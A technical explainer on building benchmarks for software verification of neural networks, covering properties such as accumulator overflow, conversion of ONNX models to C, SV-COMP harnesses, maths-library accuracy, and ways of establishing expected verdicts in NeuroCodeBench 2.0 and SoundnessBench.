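The builder cannot simply convert quality targets into properties. A target such as "at least 85% of these images" has no precondition that covers a range of inputs, and an engineer can check it by running the program 200 times. The reference outputs and labelled data are more useful because the builder can start from them to write properties that cover many inputs.

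### Properties that need no application requirements

The networks in MLPerf don't belong to a particular product, so there is no safety engineer to ask about the consequences of a missed keyword. A benchmark builder can still write properties that almost any user of the network would want.

#### No memory errors or overflow

The program should never read or write outside an array, divide by zero, or produce an integer too large for its type. The precondition can allow every input of the right size and type. SV-COMP has standard specifications for memory safety and overflow, but NeuroCodeBench 2.0 does not use them.

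For most networks, memory safety is fairly easy to check. The loops in a convolution access the same array positions whatever the image shows, so an out-of-bounds access would usually occur on every run, and a single test with a memory checker would find it. Verification adds more when the position depends on the data, as in a lookup table. Integer overflow is a better target for verification because it depends on the values and may occur only for rare inputs. In floating-point code, an excessively large result becomes infinity, which the standard check for integer overflow doesn't detect, so the builder has to assert separately that the outputs are finite.

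#### Agreement with the reference network

The quantized network should give nearly the same output as the reference. If f is the reference network and q is the quantized one, with its integer outputs converted back to the scale of f, the property is

|q(x)ⱼ − f(x)ⱼ| ≤ τ for every input x in D and every output j.

When this holds, q chooses the same label as f wherever the margin of f is greater than 2τ.

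To check this property, the builder puts both networks into one program and gives them the same input. This roughly doubles the size of the problem, and the tool has to handle integer and floating-point arithmetic together. The builder also has to specify whether f is the function on the real numbers or the 32-bit program, and whether D includes inputs that the 8-bit format can't represent. If D includes such inputs, part of the difference comes from rounding them.

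MLPerf does not supply a value for τ. Banbury and colleagues report that quantization reduced the autoencoder's AUC from 0.88 to 0.86, but this is an average effect and does not limit the difference for any single sound. The builder could measure the largest difference on the test data and set τ somewhat above it. A tool would then have to determine whether the difference exceeds τ for any other input in D. If D is very large, the property will often be false, because calibration chooses scales for typical inputs and the quantized program clips values outside the expected range.

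#### Local robustness

Local robustness is the easiest of these properties to generate in large numbers because it needs only a data set and a network that labels the chosen examples correctly. For images with 8-bit pixels, the builder can state the permitted change as a number of brightness levels. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may rise or fall by one level, the property covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, which is far too many to test individually.

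Robustness suits some Tiny tasks better than others. The keyword spotter's inputs are sound features, and a small change in one feature may not correspond to any natural change in the sound. The anomaly detector returns a score, and MLPerf uses the AUC to avoid setting a threshold between normal and abnormal, so there is no label to preserve. The builder could instead require the score to change by at most τ. The complete score averages many runs of the network on overlapping pieces of a recording, so a property of the whole score would need many copies of the network. A property of a single piece would take much less computation to check.

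The benchmark's builder still chooses the numbers in these properties. One brightness level is a natural unit for an image, but it does not come from a doorbell manufacturer's requirements. Only the properties that rule out memory errors and overflow need no such number.

### A worked example: can the running total overflow?

An 8-bit network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. A variable called the accumulator holds the running total and needs more than 8 bits.

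Assume first that the inputs and weights are signed 8-bit numbers, from −128 to 127, and that the total starts at zero, with no bias and no zero-point offset. The product with the largest absolute value is

(−128) × (−128) = 16,384 = 2¹⁴.

After n terms, the total is therefore at most n × 2¹⁴ in size. A signed 32-bit accumulator can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, so a sum of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 terms could exceed the limit by one, but a sum of 131,071 or fewer cannot overflow. This holds for any order of addition because the same bound applies to every partial sum.

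A signed 16-bit accumulator can hold values up to 32,767. Two products of 16,384 add up to 32,768, which exceeds that limit by one, so the guarantee covers only a single term.

A program that uses a zero-point offset z subtracts it from each stored input before multiplying. If z can be any signed 8-bit number, the difference can be as large as 255 in absolute value, and the largest product becomes 255 × 128 = 32,640. Subtracting an offset from the weights as well raises the maximum to 255 × 255 = 65,025. Some quantization schemes never use the weight −128, which lowers the maximum without offsets to 128 × 127 = 16,256.

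| What the program multiplies | Largest product | Safe number of terms, 32-bit | Safe number of terms, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| input × weight | 16,384 | 131,071 | 1 |
| input × weight, without the weight −128 | 16,256 | 132,104 | 2 |
| (input − offset) × weight | 32,640 | 65,793 | 1 |
| (input − offset) × (weight − offset) | 65,025 | 33,025 | 0 |

A bias b uses up part of the range before the first multiplication. If M is the largest product, the condition for a 32-bit accumulator becomes

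|b| + n · M ≤ 2³¹ − 1.

The longest sum in MLPerf Tiny's anomaly detector has 640 terms. Even with an offset on the inputs, the total is at most 640 × 32,640 = 20,889,600, about 1% of what a 32-bit accumulator can hold. Once the builder has checked that the biases are too small to cause an overflow, they know the correct verdict is "safe". Because the arithmetic is so simple, a tool that fails on this instance has trouble with the size of the program.

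The 16-bit version makes a more demanding instance. The following C function asserts that each new total fits into 16 bits:

```c
#include <assert.h>
#include <stdint.h>

int16_t dot(const int8_t *x, const int8_t *w, int n) {
    int16_t acc = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int32_t next = acc + x[i] * w[i];
        assert(next >= INT16_MIN && next <= INT16_MAX);
        acc = (int16_t)next;
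    }
    return acc;
}
```

With n = 2 and all four numbers equal to −128, the assertion fails in the second round. The explicit assertion matters because a tool that checks only for signed overflow could correctly return "safe" even though the stored total is wrong. On a processor with 32-bit integers, C computes the sum in 32 bits, where it fits, and then converts it to 16 bits, which the C standard does not count as an arithmetic overflow.

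In a trained network the weights are fixed, so the builder can replace the general bound with a more precise one. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of its negative weights. If its inputs can take any 8-bit value, with no bias or offset, the largest possible total is

127 · P + 128 · N,

which occurs when every input is 127 where the weight is positive and −128 where it is negative. Swapping these inputs gives the smallest total. The 16-bit accumulator is always safe if the absolute values of the weights add up to 255 or less. For a neuron with 640 inputs, that would require well over half the weights to be zero.

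This calculation determines whether an overflow can occur in the first layer. In later layers, the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons, and some combinations may never occur. The formula can then indicate an overflow that no real input causes, so a tool has to analyse the layers together.

### Why the name of a network isn't enough

A builder could save effort by listing only architectures, such as "ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10", and letting users obtain their own copies. In *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models*, Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues (2026) tested how much such copies can differ. They were studying hardware faults, such as a memory cell that always returns 1, not verification.

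The researchers trained ResNet20 five times in PyTorch, reaching about 91% accuracy each time. They then forced individual bits of the weights to 0 or 1, using the same list of faults for all five networks, and ran the 10,000 test images for each fault. This gave 166,270,000 predictions per network, so the list contained 16,627 faults. The share of wrong predictions differed by 0.28 percentage points (465,556 predictions) between two of the networks. The researchers call the five versions implementations, but each is a separately trained network with its own weights.

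The difference is exact for the tested faults but less certain for all of the about 17 million possible faults, because the sample was chosen to give a 1% margin of error. It still shows that copies with similar accuracy can behave differently under disturbance. A robustness property could likewise be true of one copy and false of another.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to implementations, Bolchini and colleagues converted their PyTorch networks to TensorFlow, kept the weights and injected the same faults. Accuracy without faults stayed almost the same. But the share of runs in which a fault had no effect on the scores differed between the frameworks by 4 to 7 percentage points for the ResNets and by more than 15 points for MobileNetV2. Most of these differences involved small changes in the scores, and the share of wrong labels usually differed by less than 0.1 points.

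The difference may also come from the hardware, since most of the TensorFlow experiments ran on a different graphics card from the PyTorch ones. Hardware seems less likely to affect the comparison for DeepLabV3, an image segmentation network, because the paper lists only one machine for it. In that comparison, TensorFlow had nearly one percentage point more critical errors. The researchers attribute this to the convolution algorithms, and they could not force the frameworks to use particular ones.

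Bolchini and colleagues published the trained models, the data and the fault lists for all 16 networks in their suite. They decided against ONNX because it gives too little access to a network's internals. A verification benchmark should likewise supply the exact weights and the details that determine the implementation.

MLPerf Tiny can provide implementations, because companies publish their code along with their results. In the first round, one network ran on an Arm microcontroller, a RISC-V microcontroller, a Raspberry Pi and a specialized accelerator. A builder could check the same property on several of these programs and see whether the verdict changes. This works only where the source code is complete. Reddi and colleagues note that many systems in MLPerf Inference contain proprietary inference engines and quantization tools, which a software verifier could not analyze without their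 source code.

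## How is a trained network turned into code that a verifier can check?

Software verifiers read C, but trained networks usually come as ONNX files or in the format of a training library such as Keras. NeuroCodeBench shows how to convert these networks to C. Its first version (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) contained 32 networks and 607 properties, and SV-COMP has included the benchmark since its 2024 edition.

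The adaptive cruise control network reads three numbers and must suggest an acceleration between −3 and 1. NeuroCodeBench does not include it, but Manino and colleagues designed their method for any benchmark that consists of an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB file.

### From ONNX to C

The converter onnx2c handles the network with a single command:

```
./onnx2c acc.onnx > acc.c
```

The resulting C file contains the weights as arrays and ends with a function called `entry`, which computes the network's output. In simplified form, the code for a layer with 3 inputs, 64 neurons and the ReLU activation function looks like this:

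```c
for (int i = 0; i < 64; i++) {
    float sum = bias[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 3; j++)
        sum += weight[i][j] * x[j];
    h[i] = fmaxf(sum, 0.0f);
}
```

Code like this specifies details that an ONNX file does not. Here, the running total is a 32-bit number, and the program adds the products in order from the first input to the last.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 converts four of its six categories of complete networks to C with onnx2c and the other two with keras2c. In *Keras2c*, Conlin, Erickson and colleagues (2021) describe a library of about 1,500 lines of C that reimplements the layers of Keras. They wrote it for real-time control and use it in the plasma control system of DIII-D, an American fusion experiment.

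The choice of converter can affect which networks a benchmark contains. Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a sequence of signs, traditionally use a step function that jumps from one value to another. Manino and colleagues replaced it with SoftSign or tanh to make the networks compatible with the converter keras2c.

A converter also produces only part of the program that a device runs. *Bridging the gap*, a later paper on DIII-D, reports that the first controllers there had variable execution times because of data buffering and branching logic outside the network code.

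### Why use microcontroller tools?

PyTorch and TensorFlow are far more widely used than onnx2c, but they give different results on different machines, and their code is hard for software verifiers to process. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) explains that NeuroCodeBench uses microcontroller tools because they provide all of a network's source code. Dozens of existing verifiers accept plain C, and industry does run small networks on cheap chips.

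These programs are therefore reasonable stand-ins for the code in a sensor or a small controller. They are much less like the parallel code on a GPU, and they don't represent vendor libraries that come only in compiled form. Even microcontroller products often use routines that the chip's designer optimized by hand, such as Arm's CMSIS-NN, instead of simple loops.

The compiler can widen the difference. The onnx2c instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, mention the compiler option `-ffast-math` as a way to speed up the generated code. This option lets the compiler regroup the additions in the loop above and assume that no result is infinite or undefined. Even without it, the compiler GCC normally fuses the multiplication and addition into one instruction if the processor supports it. A company relying on a verdict about the C source should turn these optimizations off.

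### The harness

The VNN-LIB property becomes a small `main` function, called a harness. For the cruise-control network, it could look like this:

```c
#include <verifier_functions.h>

void entry(const float X[3], float Y[1]);

int main(void) {
    float x[3], y[1];

    x[0] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    x[1] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    x[2] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();

    __VERIFIER_assume(x[0] >= 0.0f   && x[0] <= 50.0f);
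    __VERIFIER_assume(x[1] >= -50.0f && x[1] <= 50.0f);
    __VERIFIER_assume(x[2] >= 0.0f   && x[2] <= 150.0f);

    entry(x, y);

    if (!(y[0] >= -3.0f && y[0] <= 1.0f))
        reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

- The `#include` line adds the declarations of SV-COMP's special functions, known as intrinsic functions.
- The next line declares the function that onnx2c generated, so that `main` can call it.
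- The arrays `x` and `y` hold the network's three inputs and its output.
- Each call to `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()` returns an arbitrary 32-bit floating-point number. The verifier has to consider every possible value.
- Each `__VERIFIER_assume` lets the program continue only if its condition holds. Together, the three lines are the precondition.
- `entry(x, y)` runs the network.
- The `if` statement checks the postcondition and calls `reach_error()` if the output violates it. The program is safe if no permitted input leads to this call.
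- `return 0` ends the program normally.

SV-COMP does not allow tasks to rely on undefined behaviour, which is any behaviour the C standard doesn't define. A harness therefore has to call an intrinsic function to represent an arbitrary input, rather than leave a variable uninitialized.

An image network may need hundreds of such calls. Beyer and Strejček report that SV-COMP 2026 introduced `__VERIFIER_nondet_memory`, which fills a whole block of memory with arbitrary values. The organizers added it for programs from an Intel security module, but a benchmark builder could also use it for images.

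#### Small mistakes in translation

Because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, a literal translation of its last line would be

```c
if (y[0] < -3.0f || y[0] > 1.0f)
    reach_error();
```

Over the real numbers, this is equivalent to the check in the harness. But a program can also return NaN ("not a number"), for example after subtracting infinity from infinity. Every comparison of this kind with NaN is false, so the literal translation would accept NaN as a safe acceleration, while the harness treats it as an error.

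One of the harnesses that Manino and colleagues print uses the literal form. This is harmless there because that network's small weights and inputs between 0 and 1 cannot produce NaN, but it could hide a real failure in a network with very large weights.

Writing the input limits in code can also change them slightly. The cruise-control limits are whole numbers that a 32-bit program stores exactly, but it can't store 0.1 exactly. The constant `0.1f` is about 0.1000000015, so the condition `x <= 0.1f` allows one 32-bit value, `0.1f` itself, that the VNN-LIB condition x ≤ 0.1 excludes.

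In the first version of NeuroCodeBench, some constants in two harnesses for a lunar lander had lost their exponents. The resulting limits contradicted each other, so no input satisfied the precondition and the program could never reach the network. Such a program is safe whatever the network does, but one of the two files was labelled "unsafe". The SV-COMP community found the mistake while preparing the 2024 competition. A benchmark builder can catch such errors by temporarily replacing the postcondition with one that always fails. If a verifier still returns "safe", probably no input satisfies the precondition.

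### Merging everything into one file

The project keeps the harness and the network in separate files because many properties share a network: all 296 reinforcement learning tasks use one of three networks. Networks from keras2c also need its layer functions. However, SV-COMP expects one self-contained source file per task, so a script combines the harness, the network, any numerical libraries and the declarations of the intrinsic functions. Manino and colleagues call this step *amalgamation*, a term from the database program SQLite.

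The public repository, emanino's *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, contains the scripts and, where relevant, the original ONNX files. An engineer can therefore give the same network to a neural network verifier and compare the results.

The merged file still refers to the standard C headers. GCC's preprocessor replaces each reference with the header's full text, expands all macros and writes the result to a `.i` file. This also adds GCC-specific annotations, such as a mark on functions that allocate memory. Other tools may reject these annotations, so Manino and colleagues find them with another compiler, Clang, and then remove them. They then compile the file with GCC, using dummy versions of the intrinsic functions, to confirm that it is still a valid program.

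Preprocessing also causes problems. SV-COMP's *Relax rules to allow some un-preprocessed programs* (2025) lists several:

- Maintainers sometimes correct the `.c` file and forget the `.i` file, or the other way round.
- Somebody may preprocess a file for the wrong processor architecture.
- Different versions of the compiler or the C library produce different `.i` files from the same source.
- Standard declarations can fill most of a file, with the actual program in a few dozen lines at the end.
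- The names of constants disappear. A program that changes the rounding mode passes a named constant to the function `fesetround`, but the verifier sees only a number, whose meaning the C standard doesn't fix.

The proposal was to let SV-COMP accept ordinary `.c` files, and nobody opposed it at a community meeting in April 2025. At first, each would have to be a single file that includes only standard headers (or the threading header `pthread.h`) and defines no macros of its own. Tasks that combine several source files, such as those in NeuroCodeBench, could still use preprocessing.

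### The files that BenchExec reads

BenchExec is the program that runs each verifier on each task and enforces the time and memory limits. It needs to know which property to check and which verdict to expect. For the cruise-control task, this information would go into a short YAML file:

```yaml
format_version: '2.1'
input_files: 'acc_1_safe.i'
properties:
  - property_file: ../properties/unreach-call.prp
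    expected_verdict: true
options:
  language: C
  data_model: ILP32
```

The value `true` means the builder expects the property to hold. `ILP32` means that integers, long integers and memory addresses each have 32 bits. This setting does not determine whether a processor keeps intermediate floating-point results in a wider format.

The property file contains one line, which is the same for every NeuroCodeBench task:

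```
CHECK( init(main()), LTL(G ! call(reach_error())) )
```

The line is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about what happens over time. `init(main())` means that the program starts with a call to `main`. `G` means "at every moment" and `!` means "not", so the formula requires that the program never call `reach_error`. The C file contains everything specific to the network.

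BenchExec also needs a `.set` file, which lists the tasks in a category, and an XML file for each verifier, which gives its options and resource limits. For their experiments, Manino and colleagues reused the options that the tools' developers had submitted to SV-COMP. This reduces the risk that a tool does badly only because it was misconfigured.

### The maths library problem

The cruise-control file contains all the arithmetic that matters if its network uses only ReLU. A network with tanh or logistic activations calls functions such as `tanhf` or `expf` from the standard maths library. The preprocessed file only declares these functions, whose results depend on which library the device uses.

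IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires addition, multiplication, division and square root to be *correctly rounded*, meaning that they return the storable number closest to the exact result (in the usual rounding mode). It only recommends that languages provide functions such as the exponential, but any version that conforms to the standard must also be correctly rounded. But the C99 standard for C leaves the accuracy of both basic arithmetic and library functions to the implementation.

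Gladman, Innocente and colleagues measured how much the libraries differ in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (2025). For 32-bit functions of one variable, they could test every possible input. The table gives the largest error they found, measured in *ulps*, where one ulp is the distance between neighbouring storable numbers. A correctly rounded function is never off by more than 0.5 ulps.

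| Function | GNU libc 2.42 | LLVM libc 20.1.8 | Newlib 4.5.0 | MUSL 1.2.5 | CUDA 12.8 (Nvidia GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 1.82 |
| exponential | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.911 | 0.502 | 1.94 |
| error function | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 1.04 |
| logarithm | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.888 | 0.818 | 0.865 |

GNU libc is the usual library on Linux computers, and Newlib is common on microcontrollers. If an engineer tests a tanh network on a Linux computer and then ships it with Newlib, the shipped network differs slightly from the tested one. The library version matters too, since GNU libc adopted its correctly rounded `tanhf` only in version 2.41. According to Gladman and colleagues, the GNU and Intel libraries also select different code at run time depending on the processor.

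Correct rounding is valuable for verification because it never reverses the order of two numbers. If a ≤ b, then the rounded a is at most the rounded b, so a correctly rounded tanh never decreases. The same argument works for the logistic function if the program computes it as

1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

When x increases, −x and the exponential decrease, so the denominator cannot increase and the quotient cannot decrease. This argument does not apply to SoftSign, because x appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The error in tanh can be up to 2.19 ulps, so two neighbouring results could be in the wrong order, and their order must be checked.

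A property can therefore be true with one library and false with another. For example, the inverse hyperbolic cosine, acosh, has no real value below 1, so a program should return NaN there. Zimmermann (2026), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, reports that MUSL returns about 8.23 for one input near −2.5 million. NeuroCodeBench doesn't test acosh, but it includes the same kind of property for logarithms and the square root. Manino and colleagues assume correctly rounded functions throughout, and acknowledge that some expected verdicts may be wrong otherwise.

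### Bundling the library

A benchmark can remove the ambiguity by including the code of the mathematical functions in the task. Manino and colleagues offer two optional sets of this code, from MUSL and CORE-MATH. Of their 912 tasks, 180 call functions from the maths library.

MUSL is a compact C library whose mathematical functions build on an older library, FDLIBM. According to its documentation, only the square root is guaranteed to be correctly rounded, and the other functions have "small" errors. Bundling MUSL therefore fixes what `tanhf` computes, but the result is not always the correctly rounded value on which the expected verdicts are based.

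CORE-MATH provides correctly rounded functions, and researchers have formally verified its algorithms. Manino and colleagues left out square root, which CORE-MATH lacks, and sine and cosine, which use 128-bit arithmetic that most software verifiers don't support. They also replaced some low-level bit operations with plain C, so the bundled code differs from the published library. Many of the functions compute in 64-bit arithmetic and then convert the result to 32 bits, which may be harder for a verifier to analyse than 32-bit code.

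Either library gives the verifier more code to process, and bundling helped some tools and hindered others. More importantly, the verdict applies to a product only if the product contains the same functions. This is realistic for a microcontroller, because the manufacturer can compile the bundled files with the network, but much less so for a GPU, whose functions come from the vendor.

The libraries are improving. Zimmermann reports that the August 2026 comparison found more correctly rounded functions in the GNU and LLVM libraries, and that Intel's library now offers a correctly rounded logarithm, `cr_log`, alongside the ordinary `log`. If the libraries used on small devices do the same, benchmark builders will have less need to bundle math functions.

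### Code generators from industry

The harness needs only a C function that takes the inputs and returns the outputs, so a builder can replace onnx2c with a generator that companies use for products. Airbus Helicopters already generates C from a SCADE model for its weight estimator. The German company dSPACE has announced another commercial generator, *Neural Net Coder*, for release in mid-November 2026. It is for embedded systems such as virtual sensors, which estimate quantities that are hard or expensive to measure, like tire pressure and a battery's internal state. Virtual sensors would make good benchmark applications because engineers can often state physical limits for their outputs.

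An open-source alternative is emx-onnx-cgen, from the company emmtrix, which lists car control units and industrial controllers among its targets. According to emmtrix, the generated C has several features that should make it easier to analyse:

- It uses simple loops and no recursion.
- It fixes all array sizes and memory use in advance.
- It runs in a single thread.
- It needs only standard C headers, not a separate runtime system.

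The generator also always produces the same C code from the same ONNX file, and emmtrix checks the code's outputs against those of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX models. emmtrix's *ONNX Community Meetup 2026* (2026) announces a talk on how the developers covered all the tests in ONNX's public scoreboard for such programs. This coverage is evidence that the generator handles many operators, but tests can't prove the translation correct for every network and input. The SONNX group's formally verified operators are a step towards such a proof.

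The company designed the C code from emx-onnx-cgen as input for its Vectorizer, which rewrites the loops to process several numbers at once. Another compiler then produces the machine code. Since the Vectorizer may regroup additions, a benchmark could include the code from before and after vectorization, with the same harness for both.

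## How can a benchmark know the right answer?

Somebody has to supply the `expected_verdict` in a BenchExec file, but the correct verdict for an industrial network is usually unknown. The network has too many possible inputs to test them all, and its weights come from training, so nobody designed it to satisfy or violate the property being checked. A verifier might find the answer, but a benchmark that takes its expected verdicts from the tools it tests cannot detect their mistakes.

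One counterexample proves that an instance is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires a proof. Hard instances often have neither. Ladner and colleagues report that Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and that 2,994 remained undecided. He then deliberately included 18 undecided properties in a new benchmark of 60 instances.

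Benchmark builders who select for difficulty also tend to discard instances with known answers. For VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple verifier could easily handle. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* that no tool in the 2023 competition found a counterexample among the remaining instances, and the verifier Marabou returned "safe" on all of them. Those verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

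NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has an expected verdict for each of its 912 programs. Manino and colleagues established them in three ways:

| Method | Programs | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | mathematical functions, activation functions, polynomial approximation | 134 | 77 |
| Construction | single layers, Hopfield, SAT and Lipschitz-bounded networks | 191 | 179 |
| Counterexample replay | probability density, reinforcement learning | 125 | 206 |

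The networks in the last row come from VNN-COMP and deal with tasks such as ground collision avoidance for F-16 aircraft. They are the most realistic networks in the benchmark, but their "safe" verdicts are the least certain.

### Checking every input

A 32-bit number has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible bit patterns, so a computer that checks a billion per second can test a function of one variable on every input in just over four seconds. Manino and colleagues tested properties such as cos(x) ≤ 1, exp(x) ≥ x + 1 and log(exp(x)) = x on every input. Rounding breaks some of these properties, and 29 of the 115 programs in the two function categories are unsafe.

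Monotonicity is a property of pairs of inputs, but one pass through the storable numbers is enough to check it. If the output never falls from one number to the next, it can't fall between any two numbers further apart.

The same method also works for a whole network with one input. Manino and colleagues trained 16 networks to imitate the polynomial

g(x) = 0.125x⁴ − 0.25x³ − 0.75x² + x + 0.5

between −2 and 3. This interval contains about 2.15 billion 32-bit numbers, half of all the bit patterns, because floating-point numbers are densest near zero. For each network, the researchers tried every one of them and found the input with the largest error. They then took a small interval around that input, replaced the polynomial there with a straight line, and measured the largest distance ε* between the network and the line. The property is that the distance never exceeds a threshold ε. Three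 thresholds below ε* give unsafe programs and three above it give safe ones. Each threshold is twice the previous one, so the builders also know how close each program is to the borderline.

Two unrestricted inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take the same computer about 585 years to try. Narrowing the ranges helps only when there are few inputs. There are about 1.68 million 32-bit numbers between −1.6 and −1.4, so two inputs in that range would take 47 minutes, but three would take 150 years. These times assume that one run of the network takes a billionth of a second, which is optimistic.

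One activation function in the benchmark, GLU, has two inputs. The paper lists brute force as the source of the verdicts for GLU but does not explain how the researchers covered the pairs of input values. Brute force can handle slightly more inputs when the number format is small, since four 8-bit inputs have only as many combinations as one 32-bit input. The Collins predictor of remaining useful life has at least 400 inputs, so brute force is infeasible.

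A brute-force verdict also holds only for the mathematical library that the program used.

### Building the answer into the network

A builder can also start with a problem whose answer is known and translate it into a network. Manino and colleagues use logical formulas, which are *satisfiable* if some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Consider

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂),

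where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each bracket is a clause. The network has one neuron per clause, which returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

c₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

In general, a variable has the weight −1 if it appears plainly in the clause and +1 if it appears with "not". The constant is 1 minus the number of variables with "not". The network's first output is

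y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂,

which equals 1 only if both clauses are true.

| (x₁, x₂) | c₁ | c₂ | y₁ | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 1 | true |
| (1, 0) | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 0 | false |
| (0, 0) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 0 | false |
| (1, 1) | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 | true |

However, a network's inputs are ordinary numbers, so a verifier may also try values between 0 and 1, which can produce a false solution. Suppose we add the clauses (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂). No assignment satisfies all four clauses, but at (0.5, 0.5) all four neurons return 0, and y₁ is 1.

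A second output excludes such inputs. For each variable, the network computes

h(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

If x is at most 0.5, the ReLU term is 0 and h(x) = x, which is zero only at x = 0. If x is greater than 0.5, then h(x) = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is zero only at x = 1. Since h is never negative between 0 and 1, the sum y₂ = h(x₁) + h(x₂) is zero only if each input is 0 or 1. At (0.5, 0.5), y₂ is 1.

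The property to verify is that no input between 0 and 1 gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A satisfiable formula therefore produces an unsafe program. The original two-clause formula is satisfiable, and (0, 1) is a counterexample.

To generate a satisfiable formula, the researchers choose an assignment first and add only random clauses that agree with it. For an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replace a clause with two copies, one with an extra variable added and the other with that variable's negation. Two such steps produce the four-clause formula above. The benchmark has 48 formulas of each type, with 5 to 144 variables.

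This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic. In a 32-bit program that adds the terms from left to right, the input (1, 2⁻³⁰) also gives y₂ = 0, because 1 + 2⁻³⁰ rounds to 1. The verdict still holds because an input this close to 0 or 1 barely changes y₁, which stays near 0 or below for any assignment that violates the formula. The gap between 0 and 1 is so wide that these programs test a tool's logic well but its handling of rounding poorly.

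A construction is also only as reliable as its proof. Manino and colleagues took the idea from the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, whose authors had proposed a different condition to force inputs close to 0 or 1:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

Every x between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition for a small ε. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms are zero. The condition therefore excludes nothing, so Manino and colleagues had to replace it.

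#### Hopfield networks

Manino and colleagues built their Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a list of signs, so that the correct output is always a list of +1s. They fix slightly more than half of the inputs at 1 and let the others take any value from −1 to 1. Because no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can't lower an output. The outputs are therefore lowest when all the free inputs are −1 and highest when they are all 1. Running the network on these two inputs gives output bounds that hold for every permitted input.

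The researchers call these bounds provably correct, but half of the networks use SoftSign, which decreases in places in 32-bit arithmetic. These decreases are small, so they could make a "safe" label wrong only if the asserted limit is barely beyond the computed bound.

#### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The architecture of these networks guarantees that the output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. The k inputs range from −1.6 to −1.4, so no permitted point is further than 0.1√k from the centre x_c. It follows that

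f(x) ≤ f(x_c) + 0.1√k

for every permitted input. This bound and two looser ones give three safe programs per network. The guarantee is about real numbers, so the bound also needs enough slack to absorb the program's rounding errors.

For the unsafe programs, the researchers ran each network on 10 million random inputs and recorded the largest output, ŷ. They then asserted limits at or below ŷ. The paper gives the highest of these limits as f(x) ≤ ŷ, which none of the tested inputs violates. That program is unsafe only if some untested input gives a larger output. This is very likely, since even two inputs have nearly 3 trillion possible combinations of values, but it is not proven.

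### Hiding a counterexample in a trained network

Zhou and colleagues wanted instances with known answers that look more like ordinary image classifiers, so they developed SoundnessBench. They planted counterexamples in its networks during training.

Each of these instances starts with a random input x₀, a random label and a permitted distance ε. The researchers choose a second point within that distance and assign it a different label. They then train the network with two goals:

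- The network should give the planted point its wrong label. Training stops pushing once the wrong label leads by a small margin, because a large lead would make the point easier to find.
- The network should label everything else near x₀ correctly. At each round, an attack searches for a counterexample and the network trains on what it finds. The researchers also keep the results of several recent rounds, since fixing one weak spot often reopened an earlier one.

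The second goal matters because many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. If that attack found the planted point, the verifier would return "unsafe" without running the algorithm that the benchmark is meant to test.

The first version contained 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three well-established verifiers. The result is particularly credible for α,β-CROWN because Huan Zhang, one of the benchmark's creators, co-leads that tool's team.

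SoundnessBench can only detect wrong "safe" verdicts. Zhou and colleagues also included instances without a planted counterexample, whose correct verdicts are unknown, so that developers could not assume that every instance was unsafe. The 2025 VNN-COMP version omits these instances and is publicly described as containing only unsafe ones, so a developer could hide a bug by making a tool never return "safe" on this benchmark. Because the data are random, SoundnessBench also provides no evidence of how well a tool would handle a company's network.

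### Replaying counterexamples

For a network from a real application, the builder can at least check the counterexamples that other tools have found. Manino and colleagues converted 333 VNN-COMP instances to C. Neural network verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 of them, so the researchers ran the C programs on those inputs to see whether the violations still occurred.

At least one known counterexample held up in 206 cases. The exceptions were one property of a robot navigation network, for which all five known counterexamples failed, and one property of a network that models an oscillator, for which all six failed. The researchers removed both instances. They could not relabel the instances "safe", because another input might still violate the property.

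A "safe" verdict cannot be tested this way. For the remaining 125 instances, Manino and colleagues had to trust the neural network verifiers, which had assumed real-number arithmetic and had not analyzed the C code. More than a quarter of the benchmark's "safe" labels have this weakness. If a software verifier reports a violation in one of these programs, the error may be in the label rather than the tool.

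### Errors in the benchmark

Builders also make ordinary mistakes. While preparing the 2024 competition, the SV-COMP community found nine faulty files in the first version of NeuroCodeBench:

- Two were the lunar lander programs whose limits had lost their exponents.
- Five programs passed an integer to a comparison that expects floating-point numbers.
- Two programs labelled "safe", one for the logistic function and one for tanh, had the inequality in the postcondition the wrong way round.

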